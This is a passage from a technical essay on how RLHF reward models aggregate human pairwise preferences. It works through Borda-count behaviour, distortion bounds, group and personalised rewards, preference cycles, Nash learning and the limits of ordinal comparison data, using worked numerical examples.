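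If response a scores higher than response b, the model predicts that a is more likely than b to beat any third response, and more likely than not to beat b. So it predicts more total wins for a than for b. Since predicted and actual totals are equal, a must also have won more comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores so that the loss has a minimum even if one response wins every comparison. The penalty doesn't change the order of the responses.

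### Five people and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins 7 pairwise comparisons (2 against blue and 5 against green), blue wins 6 and green wins 2. Red therefore gets the highest score, although three of the five people prefer blue to both red and green.

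Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices puts red 0.31 above blue and blue 1.24 above green. No three scores can reproduce the real percentages, so the fit distorts all of them:

| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The model predicts the wrong winner between red and blue because it must match red's total wins, which include a unanimous win over green. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised objective would multiply the odds of red over blue by about 21.

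Without green, blue would have won by three to two. Adding green reverses the result, even though all five people prefer red to green and nobody's opinion of red and blue changes. In social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, a rule that avoids such reversals satisfies "independence of irrelevant alternatives".

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three people who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, blue would have 6 wins, green 5 and red 4, and blue would win. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, consider such tactics a less pressing concern in RLHF than in elections, because there are very many possible responses and RLHF scores each of them instead of picking a single winner.

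An option's Borda count can also be interpreted as the share of the other options that a person ranks below it, averaged over people. Red gets (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7, blue gets 0.6 and green 0.2. The calculation uses only positions, so a last place counts the same whether the person mildly dislikes the option or can't tolerate it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose 80% of users rate an answer that mentions the grant 0.9 and one that omits it 1.0, while the other 20% rate them 1.0 and 0.2. Mentioning the grant gives the higher average benefit, 0.92 compared with 0.84, but the answer that omits it wins 80% of comparisons and gets the higher score.

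Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order does match the order of average benefit when people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, except for some unusual distributions. The grant example doesn't meet these conditions because opinions differ much more about one answer than about the other.

### How the choice of pairs changes the winner

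Annotators rarely compare every pair equally often, because developers usually sample the responses from a policy that generates some far more often than others. If the two responses in a pair are sampled independently from the same source, the proof still works, but the scores follow a weighted Borda count, in which each opposing response counts in proportion to how often the source produces it.

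In the colour example, blue does better than red by 0.1 against an opponent that is itself red or blue (counting a draw against oneself as half a win). Red does better than blue by 0.4 against green. If g is the share of draws that are green, red gets the higher score when

0.4g > 0.1(1 − g), or g > 0.2.

So the same five people would produce a reward model that favours red if the policy writes green 25% of the time, but blue if it writes green 15% of the time. If the two responses in a pair are not independent draws, for example because the developer always pairs an old model's response with a new one's, the scores need not follow any Borda count.

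### Distortion: how much average welfare the fit can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much this matters to the average user. They suppose that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses a over b with probability σ(s · (u(a) − u(b))). A larger s means more consistent choices. (The paper calls this number β, which here already stands for the KL coefficient.) The distortion of a training method is

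best attainable average utility / average utility of the trained policy,

in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the benefit they could have had.

The results depend on the quantity

D = (s/2) · (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s).

If a person picks the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, s is log 99, or about 4.60, and D is about 2.34. Without a limit on KL divergence, RLHF selects the Borda winner, whose distortion is at most D², or about 5.5, so it guarantees 18% of the best attainable average utility. Nash learning, explained in the next section, has a distortion of exactly D, so it guarantees 43%. No method can guarantee more if each person makes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the Borda count's worst-case distortion is greater than D, so for this s it lies between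 2.34 and 5.5.

D measures how much the logistic curve bends. In the middle of the curve, a small difference in utility changes the probability of a choice at a rate of s/4, or 1.15. Going from no difference to the largest possible one changes the probability by 0.49. The ratio of 1.15 to 0.49 is 2.34. Small preferences therefore influence the data more, relative to their size, than large ones.

For example, suppose 2.3% of people have utility 1 for response A and 0 for everything else, while the rest have utility 0 for A and 0.01 for every other response. With s = 4.60, people split evenly on every pair. A has an average utility of 0.023 and the others about 0.01, but the comparisons don't distinguish A from the others. With many responses, any rule based only on these comparisons will usually pick one of the others.

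The proof uses straight lines to bound the curve from above and below. For responses x and y with average utilities U(x) and U(y), the share of people who choose x over y is at most

1/2 + (s/4) · U(x) − (σ(s) − 1/2) · U(y).

Nash learning produces a policy that wins at least half the time against any other permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Substituting that policy for y shows that its utility is at most D times that of the Nash policy. The Borda winner is only guaranteed to do well on average against all the responses. The proof must therefore compare it with that average and then compare the average with the best response, so the factor D enters twice.

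### When the KL limit makes the loss worse

RLHF can do much worse when it has to stay close to a reference policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can then grow exponentially with s. To illustrate their construction, let s be 4.60 again. For 95% of people, response C has utility 1, A has 0.22 and B has 0. For the other 5%, B has utility 1 and the other two have 0. In the comparison data, 98% of the responses are C, 1% are A and 1% are B.

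Nearly every comparison that involves A or B is against C. A beats C 5.1% of the time and B beats C 5.9% of the time, so B gets the higher score. About 70% of people would choose A over B, but only one sampled pair in 5,000 compares them. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B half the time each and almost never produces C, and the KL limit lets the trained policy drop A or B but not make C common. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to B, which gives an average utility of 0.05. Moving it to A would have given 0.21.

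The example requires the compared responses to differ greatly from those the reference policy generates. A developer who compares the policy's own responses, as Ouyang and colleagues mostly did, avoids this mismatch at the start of training. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case. If developers can choose the pairs freely, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. The bound for Nash learning is still D under every KL limit and every way of choosing pairs.

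These are worst cases over imagined populations, and Gölz and colleagues did not estimate the loss for any real dataset. The definition also assumes that one person's utility of 0.5 counts as much as another's, which no comparison can confirm. The results are stronger as a warning about data collection, because they show that even with unlimited labels, a reward model can be wrong about the very responses the policy has to choose between.

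### Scores read as probabilities

The Borda theorem determines the order of the scores but not what their sizes mean. In particular, e^r(a) divided by its sum over all responses need not be the share of people whose first choice is response a. For the five people, this formula gives red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%, but the actual first-choice shares are 40%, 60% and 0%. A policy trained at β = 1 from a reference policy that produces each colour equally often would match the fitted shares, so 11% of its answers would be green, which is nobody's first choice.

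*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of error in a setting where the true probabilities were known. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an obstacle, and each push ends in one of 12 outcomes. The researchers ran every push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, which gave the exact frequency of each outcome. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to predict these frequencies accurately. They then continued training it with the Bradley–Terry loss on truthful comparisons, in which the winner was whichever of two outcomes was closer to what had happened.

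With 64 comparisons for each situation, the probability that the model gave to outcomes that never occurred there rose from 0.8% to 39% in one run and 43% in another. More data did not help, because the loss is lowest at about that level. A different loss that accounted for how the judge picked winners kept the probability below 1% with the same comparisons. The robot also became too cautious, wrongly refusing to push in about 13% of situations under a fixed safety threshold, up from 1.7%.

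The cause is easier to see with a cube that is equally likely to end up on the left or the right, but never ends up in the middle. The outcome closer to what happened wins each comparison, so the middle beats the left when the cube lands on the right, and beats the right when it lands on the left. Every pair splits evenly, so the fitted model gives the middle a probability of one third, even though the cube never lands there. Similarly, a compromise between two groups can win half its comparisons without being anyone's first choice.

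The experiment used one simulated task, one model and a judge that followed a fixed rule, so the size of the error may not carry over to human preferences. The experiment also confirms that the choice of pairs matters. When the team drew candidates mostly from the model's own predictions, the order of the scores differed from the Borda count in 107 of 153 situations.

### Training for the worst-off group

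One remedy is to give each group of people its own reward model and train the policy for whichever group it serves worst. Chakraborty and colleagues took this approach in 2024 with MaxMin-RLHF. The developer needs comparisons sorted into groups, either by recorded traits such as age or by clustering annotators who make similar choices. After fitting a reward model r_g to each group g, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

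min over g of E[r_g(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In the grant example, the worst-off group has a reward of 0.9 if the answer mentions the grant and 0.2 if it doesn't. The policy therefore mentions the grant, even though 80% of users would prefer that it didn't.

Group size doesn't affect this objective. Suppose 99% of people give blue a reward of 1 and red 0, and the other 1% do the reverse. Ignoring the KL penalty, the policy maximises the lowest group reward by writing each colour half the time, so 1% of people determine half the output. A group that nothing satisfies could have even more influence, because it would always be the worst off.

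The objective also compares scores from different reward models, so an arbitrary constant added to one group's scores can change which group counts as the worst off. Ensembles that take the minimum score have the same problem. A centring term would fix it, but a gap of 1 could still mean more to one group than to another.

Grouping annotators by traits also requires a reward model for each group and leaves less data for each model. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, add that traits explain only part of the variation in people's choices, so annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Very small groups may also not supply enough comparisons to train on.

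### A reward for each user

Personalised reward models score a response for a particular user. The developer records who made each comparison and fits a score r(x, y, z), where z is a short list of numbers that describes the user's tastes. The loss is the usual one, computed with these scores. All users share the network's parameters, so training on one user's choices also helps the network predict the choices of others with a similar z.

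Methods differ in how they find z. Gölz and colleagues describe a method by Poddar and colleagues (2024) that infers z from the comparisons a user has already made. Chen and colleagues (2024) place users and responses in the same space and assume that users prefer the responses closest to them. Their method can place a new user after a few comparisons.

In the colour example, a model that identified each person's tastes would give red to two people and blue to three, so everyone would get their first choice. No single score can do this. The distributional reward models of the previous section can't do it either, because they predict how widely opinions vary but not which user holds which opinion.

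Personalisation requires the developer to store identifiable choices and collect enough from each person. Until a new user has made some choices, the system can only offer them a typical answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, some of these methods also need strong assumptions about how tastes vary, and personalisation can create echo chambers. Prompting a model to adopt a certain point of view avoids the extra training, but Halpern and colleagues report evidence that the results are often inconsistent or stereotyped.

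### What anonymous comparisons cannot recover

Many preference datasets don't record who made each choice. The developer then knows only what share of people prefer each response in each pair, and very different populations can produce the same shares. Consider two:

| | Half of the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| Population 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B |

In both populations, people split evenly on every pair. B is nobody's first choice in population 1 but is the first choice of half the people in population 2. More comparisons would give more precise estimates of the even splits but wouldn't show which population they came from. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. The shares of people who hold each ranking add up to one, so there are five unknowns, but the pairs give only three numbers.

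If each person ranked all three responses, the developer would see how common each ranking is. Recording which annotator made each comparison would provide the same information if each annotator compared all three pairs and answered consistently. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings, but the Bradley–Terry loss treated each ranking as a set of separate pairs.

Rankings of three are not always enough to recover the full mixture of preferences when there are more than three responses. Four responses have 24 possible rankings, so there are 23 unknown shares, since the shares sum to one. The six pairs give six numbers, and each of the four sets of three adds at most two more, for at most 14 in total. To recover the rest, a developer needs longer rankings or must assume that people fall into a few types whose choices follow a simple model.

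### Ensembles that split as people do

Halpern and colleagues accept that the real groups cannot be recovered and aim only to reproduce the splits. Their method trains several reward models with weights that add up to one. The ensemble is "pairwise calibrated" if, for each pair, the total weight of the models that score a response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the five people, an ensemble is perfectly calibrated if one model ranks blue, red, green with a weight of 0.6 and another ranks red, green, blue with a weight of 0.4. The models in this ensemble are meant to rank responses differently, whereas earlier ensembles combined several estimates of the same score.

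The training data must contain several annotators' choices for each pair, but need not identify the annotators. The first reward model learns from soft labels, which give the share of annotators who chose each response, using a squared-error loss instead of the usual logarithmic loss. Each later model trains on the remaining error, which is that share minus the total weight of the existing models that prefer the response. After adding each model, the developer adjusts all the weights to minimise the squared error.

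A small ensemble can represent a large population, just as a small random sample can in a poll. If each of k models copied one person chosen at random, the expected squared error for a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of people who prefer the first response. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 models would keep the expected squared error within 0.01 for a population of any size. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, so the training method is only a heuristic. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove members with extreme preferences with only a limited loss of calibration.

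They trained ensembles of eight 8-billion-parameter models on each of four datasets and measured the squared error on new prompts. On every dataset, two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error that any single reward model could reach, and improvement slowed at around six models.

That benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds. It treats a single reward model as predicting that everyone prefers the same response, so even a model that always picks the majority's choice has a squared error of 0.16 on a pair that splits 60–40. Predicting 0.5 would give an error of only 0.01. If the majority's average share is q, always predicting 0.5 beats even that model by an average of 0.75 − q. The average share was 63% in MultiPref and 74% in HelpSteer2, so an ensemble that gave equal weight to a reward model and its exact opposite would beat the benchmark on both, even though it would predict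 0.5 for every pair. It would not beat it on the other two datasets, where the shares were 76% and 84%. A better test would compare the ensemble with the predicted probabilities of one Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels.

Reproducing the splits also doesn't ensure that the ensemble's members resemble real people. An ensemble whose members rank responses as population 2 does is perfectly calibrated for population 1. If the developer trained a policy on each member and picked a policy at random for each request, half the answers would be B, which nobody in population 1 ranks first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise comparisons cannot show what share of people rank each response first.

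Training time grows with the number of reward models, and each one needs its own policy. The developer can show users several policies' answers, merge the answers into one, let users pick a policy, or choose a policy at random according to the weights. In the experiments, which did not include trained policies, each reward model ranked 100 responses to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed, but training each model on the others' errors encourages differences whether or not they match any real point of view.

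### Compromise, majority or personal answers

Suppose that each of the five people gets a benefit of 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their last. The approaches then give:

| Approach | Output | The two who favour red | The three who favour blue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Bradley–Terry score | Red | 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Majority rule | Blue | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
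| Worst-off group | Red two thirds of the time, otherwise blue | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Calibrated ensemble, one policy at random | Red 40%, blue 60% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Personal reward | Each person's favourite | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue for majority rule. They find it counterintuitive for a system to answer red when most people prefer blue to every other colour, and they object that an option nobody prefers to red can determine the winner. Red can be defended on the grounds that it is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people in five. This defence depends on how much the other three like red. Red has a higher average value than blue only if they value it more than a third as much as blue, which can't be determined from their rankings.

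Majority rule also suits elections better than RLHF. Dai and Fleisig point out that an election has a fixed list of candidates and usually a full ballot from every voter. In RLHF the possible responses are practically endless, each annotator sees only a few, and the reward model must score responses that nobody has judged. They doubt that requiring a majority's first choice to win has a clear meaning in that setting.

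Personal answers do best in the table because one person's colour doesn't affect anyone else. Many of the disagreements in earlier sections, such as whether to recommend a necklace in 53 words or 356, also affect only the user. The case for personal answers is weaker when they affect others. A user should not get a list of ways to physically punish a pet just because a personal reward model predicts that they would choose it. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small to limit extreme personalisation. On highly contested questions, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the public's split.

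Compromise and majority rule are therefore mainly ways to choose a policy that everyone must share. Which is right depends partly on the annotators' role. Majority rule is easier to justify when annotators represent the public than when, in Coyne's terms, they extend the developer's own judgement.

Developers can collect labels before choosing a rule for combining people's preferences. Dai and Fleisig distinguish predicting preferences about new responses from combining those preferences, and observe that RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on prediction. A model that predicts the share of people who prefer one response to another, without forcing those shares to fit a single score, would separate the two tasks. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count and majority rule can both be calculated from such shares. A developer could therefore change the rule without retraining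 the model.

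## Preferences that form cycles

Majority rule gives no answer when every option loses to some other option. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which three people rank three colours:

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Red | Green | Blue |
| Second choice | Blue | Red | Green |
| Third choice | Green | Blue | Red |

Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, which is called the Condorcet paradox.

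No single score can represent these majorities. The first two require r(red) > r(blue) > r(green), which implies r(red) > r(green), but the third requires r(green) > r(red).

Each colour wins half its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for each pair, when the actual split is two to one. Chance variation in training will still leave one colour with a slightly higher score, and a small β will magnify that lead.

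The fit is worse if the dataset leaves out a pair. If annotators compare only red with blue and blue with green, the fitted gaps are 0.69 each, and the model predicts that 80% of people prefer red to green, when only 33% do. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the same paradox to show that the learned reward depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, some score puts the majority's choice higher in every pair exactly when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. But Bradley–Terry training may not find that score. The five people in the previous section had no majority cycle, yet the fit put red above blue even though most of them preferred blue.

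### Cycles in one person's choices

One person's choices can also form a cycle. Suppose someone compares explanations of 100, 200 and 300 words, and the longer ones are more accurate. They ignore a difference of 100 words and choose the more accurate explanation, so they prefer 300 words to 200 and 200 to 100. But a difference of 200 words matters more to them than the gain in accuracy, so they prefer 100 words to 300.

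Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences* is the classic reference on such cycles. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe whether people really have them as a long-standing research question. It is hard to settle because inconsistent answers can look like a cycle. The repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was consistent with people picking their usual favourite 80% of the time. A person with a perfectly consistent ranking who chose this unreliably would appear to have a cycle in

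0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%

of sets of three responses. Choosing at random would produce cycles in 25%. A researcher therefore has to ask each question several times before calling a cycle real.

### How often cycles appear in the data

There appears to be no published count of cycles among people comparing language-model responses. Many datasets couldn't supply one, because a cycle can't occur when a prompt has only two responses, or within one person's ranking of several, which is the format Ouyang and colleagues used. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but the transitivity test it describes was of language models acting as judges.

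The largest body of human evidence concerns a departure from Bradley–Terry that is not evidence of cycles. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models' answers. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' scores predicted, perhaps because voters focus on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard order.

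Model judges produce cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare responses to each instruction within four sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4 to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21 to 23%, close to the 25% that random choices would give. Position bias, the tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt, caused some of the inconsistency. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models formed no cycles when averaged over all instructions.

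Both judges are now old, and stronger models seem to be more consistent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.67 between the capability of 20 models and how often their choices on Quora questions formed cycles. The correlation weakened to −0.60 when the researchers left out models with strong position biases.

Researchers disagree about what such cycles mean. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles from preference data improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concludes that most cycles are noise. That conclusion is plausible but uncertain, because removing real cycles would also improve results on a test based on a single correct ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests instead that one model may answer according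 to different consistent rankings on different occasions, so its pooled answers form a cycle as Ana's, Bob's and Carla's do.

### A theorem about many responses

With little data on how often majority cycles occur, Liu and colleagues calculated how often they should. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of the draws gave a cycle. They also proved that, for n responses and at least three annotators,

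P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The theorem assumes that each annotator draws a ranking independently and that all rankings are equally likely.

The probability rises so quickly because a larger set of responses contains more groups of three that could form a cycle. A set of 99 responses can be divided into 33 separate groups of three. Under the assumption, the order within one group is independent of the order within any other. Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 combinations, of which 12 form a cycle, so each group has a 1 in 18 chance of containing one. The probability that none of the 33 groups contains a cycle is (17/18)³³, or about 15%. The probability of at least one cycle among the 99 responses is therefore at least about 85%.

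Nearly all real annotators prefer a clear answer to gibberish, so they don't rank responses at random. A second version of the theorem allows some responses to be more popular than others. Each response i has a weight λᵢ between fixed bounds, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight.

This assumption limits what the theorem shows about reward models. Under it, the probability that a person ranks i above j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model. In the population the annotators come from, majorities would never form a cycle, and a reward model could correctly predict the share of people who prefer i to j for every pair. The theorem's cycles appear because a small panel differs from that population by chance. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. That follows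 if the developer wants to reproduce the panel's own majorities, but not if the panel is a sample of a larger public.

### Vectors in place of scores

A model that reads both responses together can represent any pattern of preferences, including cycles, but comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 passes. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a general preference model that needs only 64 passes, because it turns each response into a vector and calculates preferences from the vectors.

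In two dimensions, let response i have the vector (aᵢ, bᵢ). Its preference score against response j is

s(i, j) = bᵢaⱼ − aᵢbⱼ,

and the probability that people choose i is σ(s(i, j)). The product is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the responses reverses its sign, so the two probabilities always add up to one. If every vector has the form (1, r), the score is rᵢ − rⱼ and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. Larger versions use several pairs of dimensions and add up the products.

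If the vectors have length 1 and point at angles θᵢ and θⱼ, the score is sin(θᵢ − θⱼ). With blue at 0°, red at 120° and green at 240°, red is 120° ahead of blue, green is 120° ahead of red, and blue is 120° ahead of green. Since sin 120° is about 0.87, each colour beats the one behind it with probability σ(0.87), or about 0.70. The model also multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the prompt. A factor of 0.8 would reproduce the true share of two thirds.

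The team tested the model on artificial cycles built from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The general preference model predicted all these comparisons correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got 50 to 63% right. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the result confirms the mathematics but doesn't show whether people's preferences form cycles.

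The team also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs and tested them on the original RewardBench. The best general preference model with 2 billion parameters scored 82.3%, compared with 74.9% for Bradley–Terry. With 8 billion parameters, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. This benchmark has only two responses per prompt, so it can't contain a cycle, and the gains must come from something else. The extra dimensions and the prompt-dependent factor may make the model easier to fit.

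Policies trained with the general preference model had mixed results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares a policy's answers with a reference model's. After three rounds of training, their win rates were 0.7 to 4.1 points higher than those of policies trained with Bradley–Terry. But their answers were also longer, and their length-corrected win rates were 1.4 to 4.5 points lower.

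### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

Suppose a fourth colour is better than red, blue and green. The two-dimensional model with vectors of length 1 cannot represent this, because a response beats only those less than 180° behind it, and red, blue and green are spread around the whole circle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding dimensions solves this problem for some cycles, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there are other cycles where no vector can beat every member.

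Their solution, published in May 2026, adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + vᵢᵀWvⱼ,

where W is a skew-symmetric matrix. The difference in scores is the transitive part, and the product of the vectors is meant to be the cyclic part. If the fourth colour has a score 2 higher than the others and the product never exceeds 1 in size, it beats each of them at least σ(1) = 73% of the time.

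Singh and Davidov (2024), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, make a similar division for paired comparisons in general. When every pair has a preference score, a response's transitive value is its average score against all the responses, counting zero against itself. The cyclic part of a pair's score is what remains after subtracting the difference between the two responses' transitive values. Red, blue and green each average zero, so their preferences are entirely cyclic.

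On RewardBench 2, the combined model with 2 billion parameters scored 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for the best general preference model and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for both alternatives. These gains of 1.2 and 0.9 points over the best alternative are about as large as the effects of minor design choices. Removing individual components from the 8-billion-parameter model gave scores from 70.0% to 71.3%, and a version without one of the recommended constraints scored highest.

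There is also little evidence that the vectors captured cycles. The cyclic part is fully separate from the ranking only if the vectors average zero, but in one trained model their average was about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues accept that the supposedly cyclic part may therefore contain some of the ranking.

Their best results for trained policies came from a schedule that reduced the weight of the cyclic part. In round t, they multiplied the transitive part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part had a weight of 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. With the 2-billion-parameter preference model, the resulting policy won 44.8% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, 1.75 points more than with constant weights. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, it won 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for a policy trained with Bradley–Terry.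 Language models judged both tests. Because the schedule also strengthened the transitive part, these gains don't show that modelling cycles helped.

### Nash learning

Even with a model that represents cycles, a developer still has to decide what the policy should write. Nash learning from human feedback treats this as a game between two players. Each player proposes a response to the same prompt, and the player whose response people prefer wins. For policies π and π′, let P(π beats π′) be the average probability that a person prefers a response from π to one from π′. The developer looks for the policy that maximises

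min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

This policy is a Nash equilibrium of the game, so no opponent can beat it more than half the time. This property explains its lower worst-case distortion in the previous section.

Suppose a policy writes red, blue and green with probabilities p_R, p_B and p_G. Against an opponent that always writes one colour, its chance of winning is:

- against red: 1/2 + (p_G − p_B)/6
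- against blue: 1/2 + (p_R − p_G)/6
- against green: 1/2 + (p_B − p_R)/6

The three differences add up to zero. Unless all of them are zero, at least one is negative, so some opponent wins more than half the time. The only equilibrium is therefore to write each colour one third of the time. A policy that always wrote red would lose to green in two comparisons out of three.

The equilibrium also changes gradually when the population does. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of nearly equal size whose preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the groups' sizes can change which response scores highest, but it hardly moves the equilibrium probabilities.

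The shares can be unequal when the majorities differ in size. In a cycle of three, each response's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. A larger majority for red over blue would make the policy write green more often, because green beats red.

Social choice theorists had already studied this solution as maximal lotteries, an idea that dates back to Germain Kreweras's work in 1965. Let M(a, b) be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery π assigns a probability to each option, and it is maximal if its expected margin Σ π(a)π′(b)M(a, b) is at least zero against every other lottery π′. Dividing the margins by twice the number of people and adding one half gives the winning probabilities of the game, so the solutions are the same. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning approximates maximal lotteries.

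Unlike the Borda count, maximal lotteries are also consistent when the options include clones, which are near-copies that everyone ranks next to each other. This is useful for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways.

### What Nash learning costs

A reward model gives training a fixed target, but in Nash learning the target changes with the opponent. If each new policy learns only to beat the last one, training can cycle from red to green to blue and back to red. Many methods for such games converge only if the developer averages all past policies, which would mean storing many copies of a large language model. Munos and colleagues avoid this with Nash-MD, an algorithm whose opponent is a mixture of the current and initial policies. They prove that the final policy converges to the equilibrium of a KL-penalised game, but only for policies that store a separate probability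 for each response, not for neural networks.

The answers are also random, so a user who asks the same question twice may get different recommendations. In the colour example, Ana, Bob and Carla each get their last choice one third of the time. This is fairer than always giving Carla red, but people are no more satisfied on average.

Randomisation doesn't always protect minorities either. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Without a KL penalty, the policy would produce only that response, even if it won every comparison by just 51 to 49. They also show that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows, but this result depends on the same assumptions about rankings as their theorem on cycles.

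Modelling cycles helps a developer only if real preferences contain cycles that matter. To find out, researchers would need to collect repeated human judgements of every pair among three or more responses and check whether the cycles persist. They would also need to compare a preference model that allows cycles with an equally flexible one that doesn't. If the first model did better only on sets of responses with persistent cycles, its advantage would be hard to attribute to extra capacity alone.

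## What a comparison leaves out

Even when a single annotator is honest, well-informed and consistent, their choice between two responses doesn't record how much better the preferred response is, why they preferred it, or whether either response is good enough to use.

Suppose an annotator compares a new model with an old one on ten prompts. On nine prompts, the new model's answer is worth 1 point more to the annotator. On the tenth, it recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and is worth 20 points less. The new model wins 90% of the comparisons but is worse by 11 points overall. If the medical answer had been worth only 1 point less, the annotator would have made the same ten choices, but the new model would have been better by 8 points overall.

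### Why choices can't settle trade-offs

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only pairwise comparisons can always select the most preferred feasible model, however many comparisons it has. A model is feasible if training can reach it, given the network's capacity and the limit on KL divergence.

The proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better medical answer and model 2 gives the better joke. One developer values the better medical answer at 20 and the better joke at 1, so prefers model 1. Another values them at 1 and 20, so prefers model 2. Both developers would choose the same response to each prompt, so their datasets are identical. The algorithm must therefore select the same model for both developers, even though one of them prefers the other model.

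The theorem matters only if training involves trade-offs. If training could produce a model that gives the better answer to both prompts, choices would be enough to identify that model. To show that trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples while they trained a policy with DPO. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it began. However, some of those increases may reflect wrong labels or poor generalisation rather than quality that the policy gave up for gains elsewhere.

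Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, calculate how large the loss can be. They describe a pretrained model as a set of m strategies, and further training as learning which one to use for each prompt. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so it must often use one strategy for prompts that need different ones. They prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some objective for which the best attainable utility exceeds the trained model's by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. Gölz and colleagues found a similar loss when people disagree. Here the differences are between prompts rather than people, so the loss can occur with a single annotator.

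Suppose a model can't tell three kinds of problem apart. A direct strategy scores 1, 1 and 0 on them, while a careful strategy that checks its steps scores 0.9 on each. The direct strategy wins two of the three comparisons, but the careful one has the higher total, 2.7 to 2.

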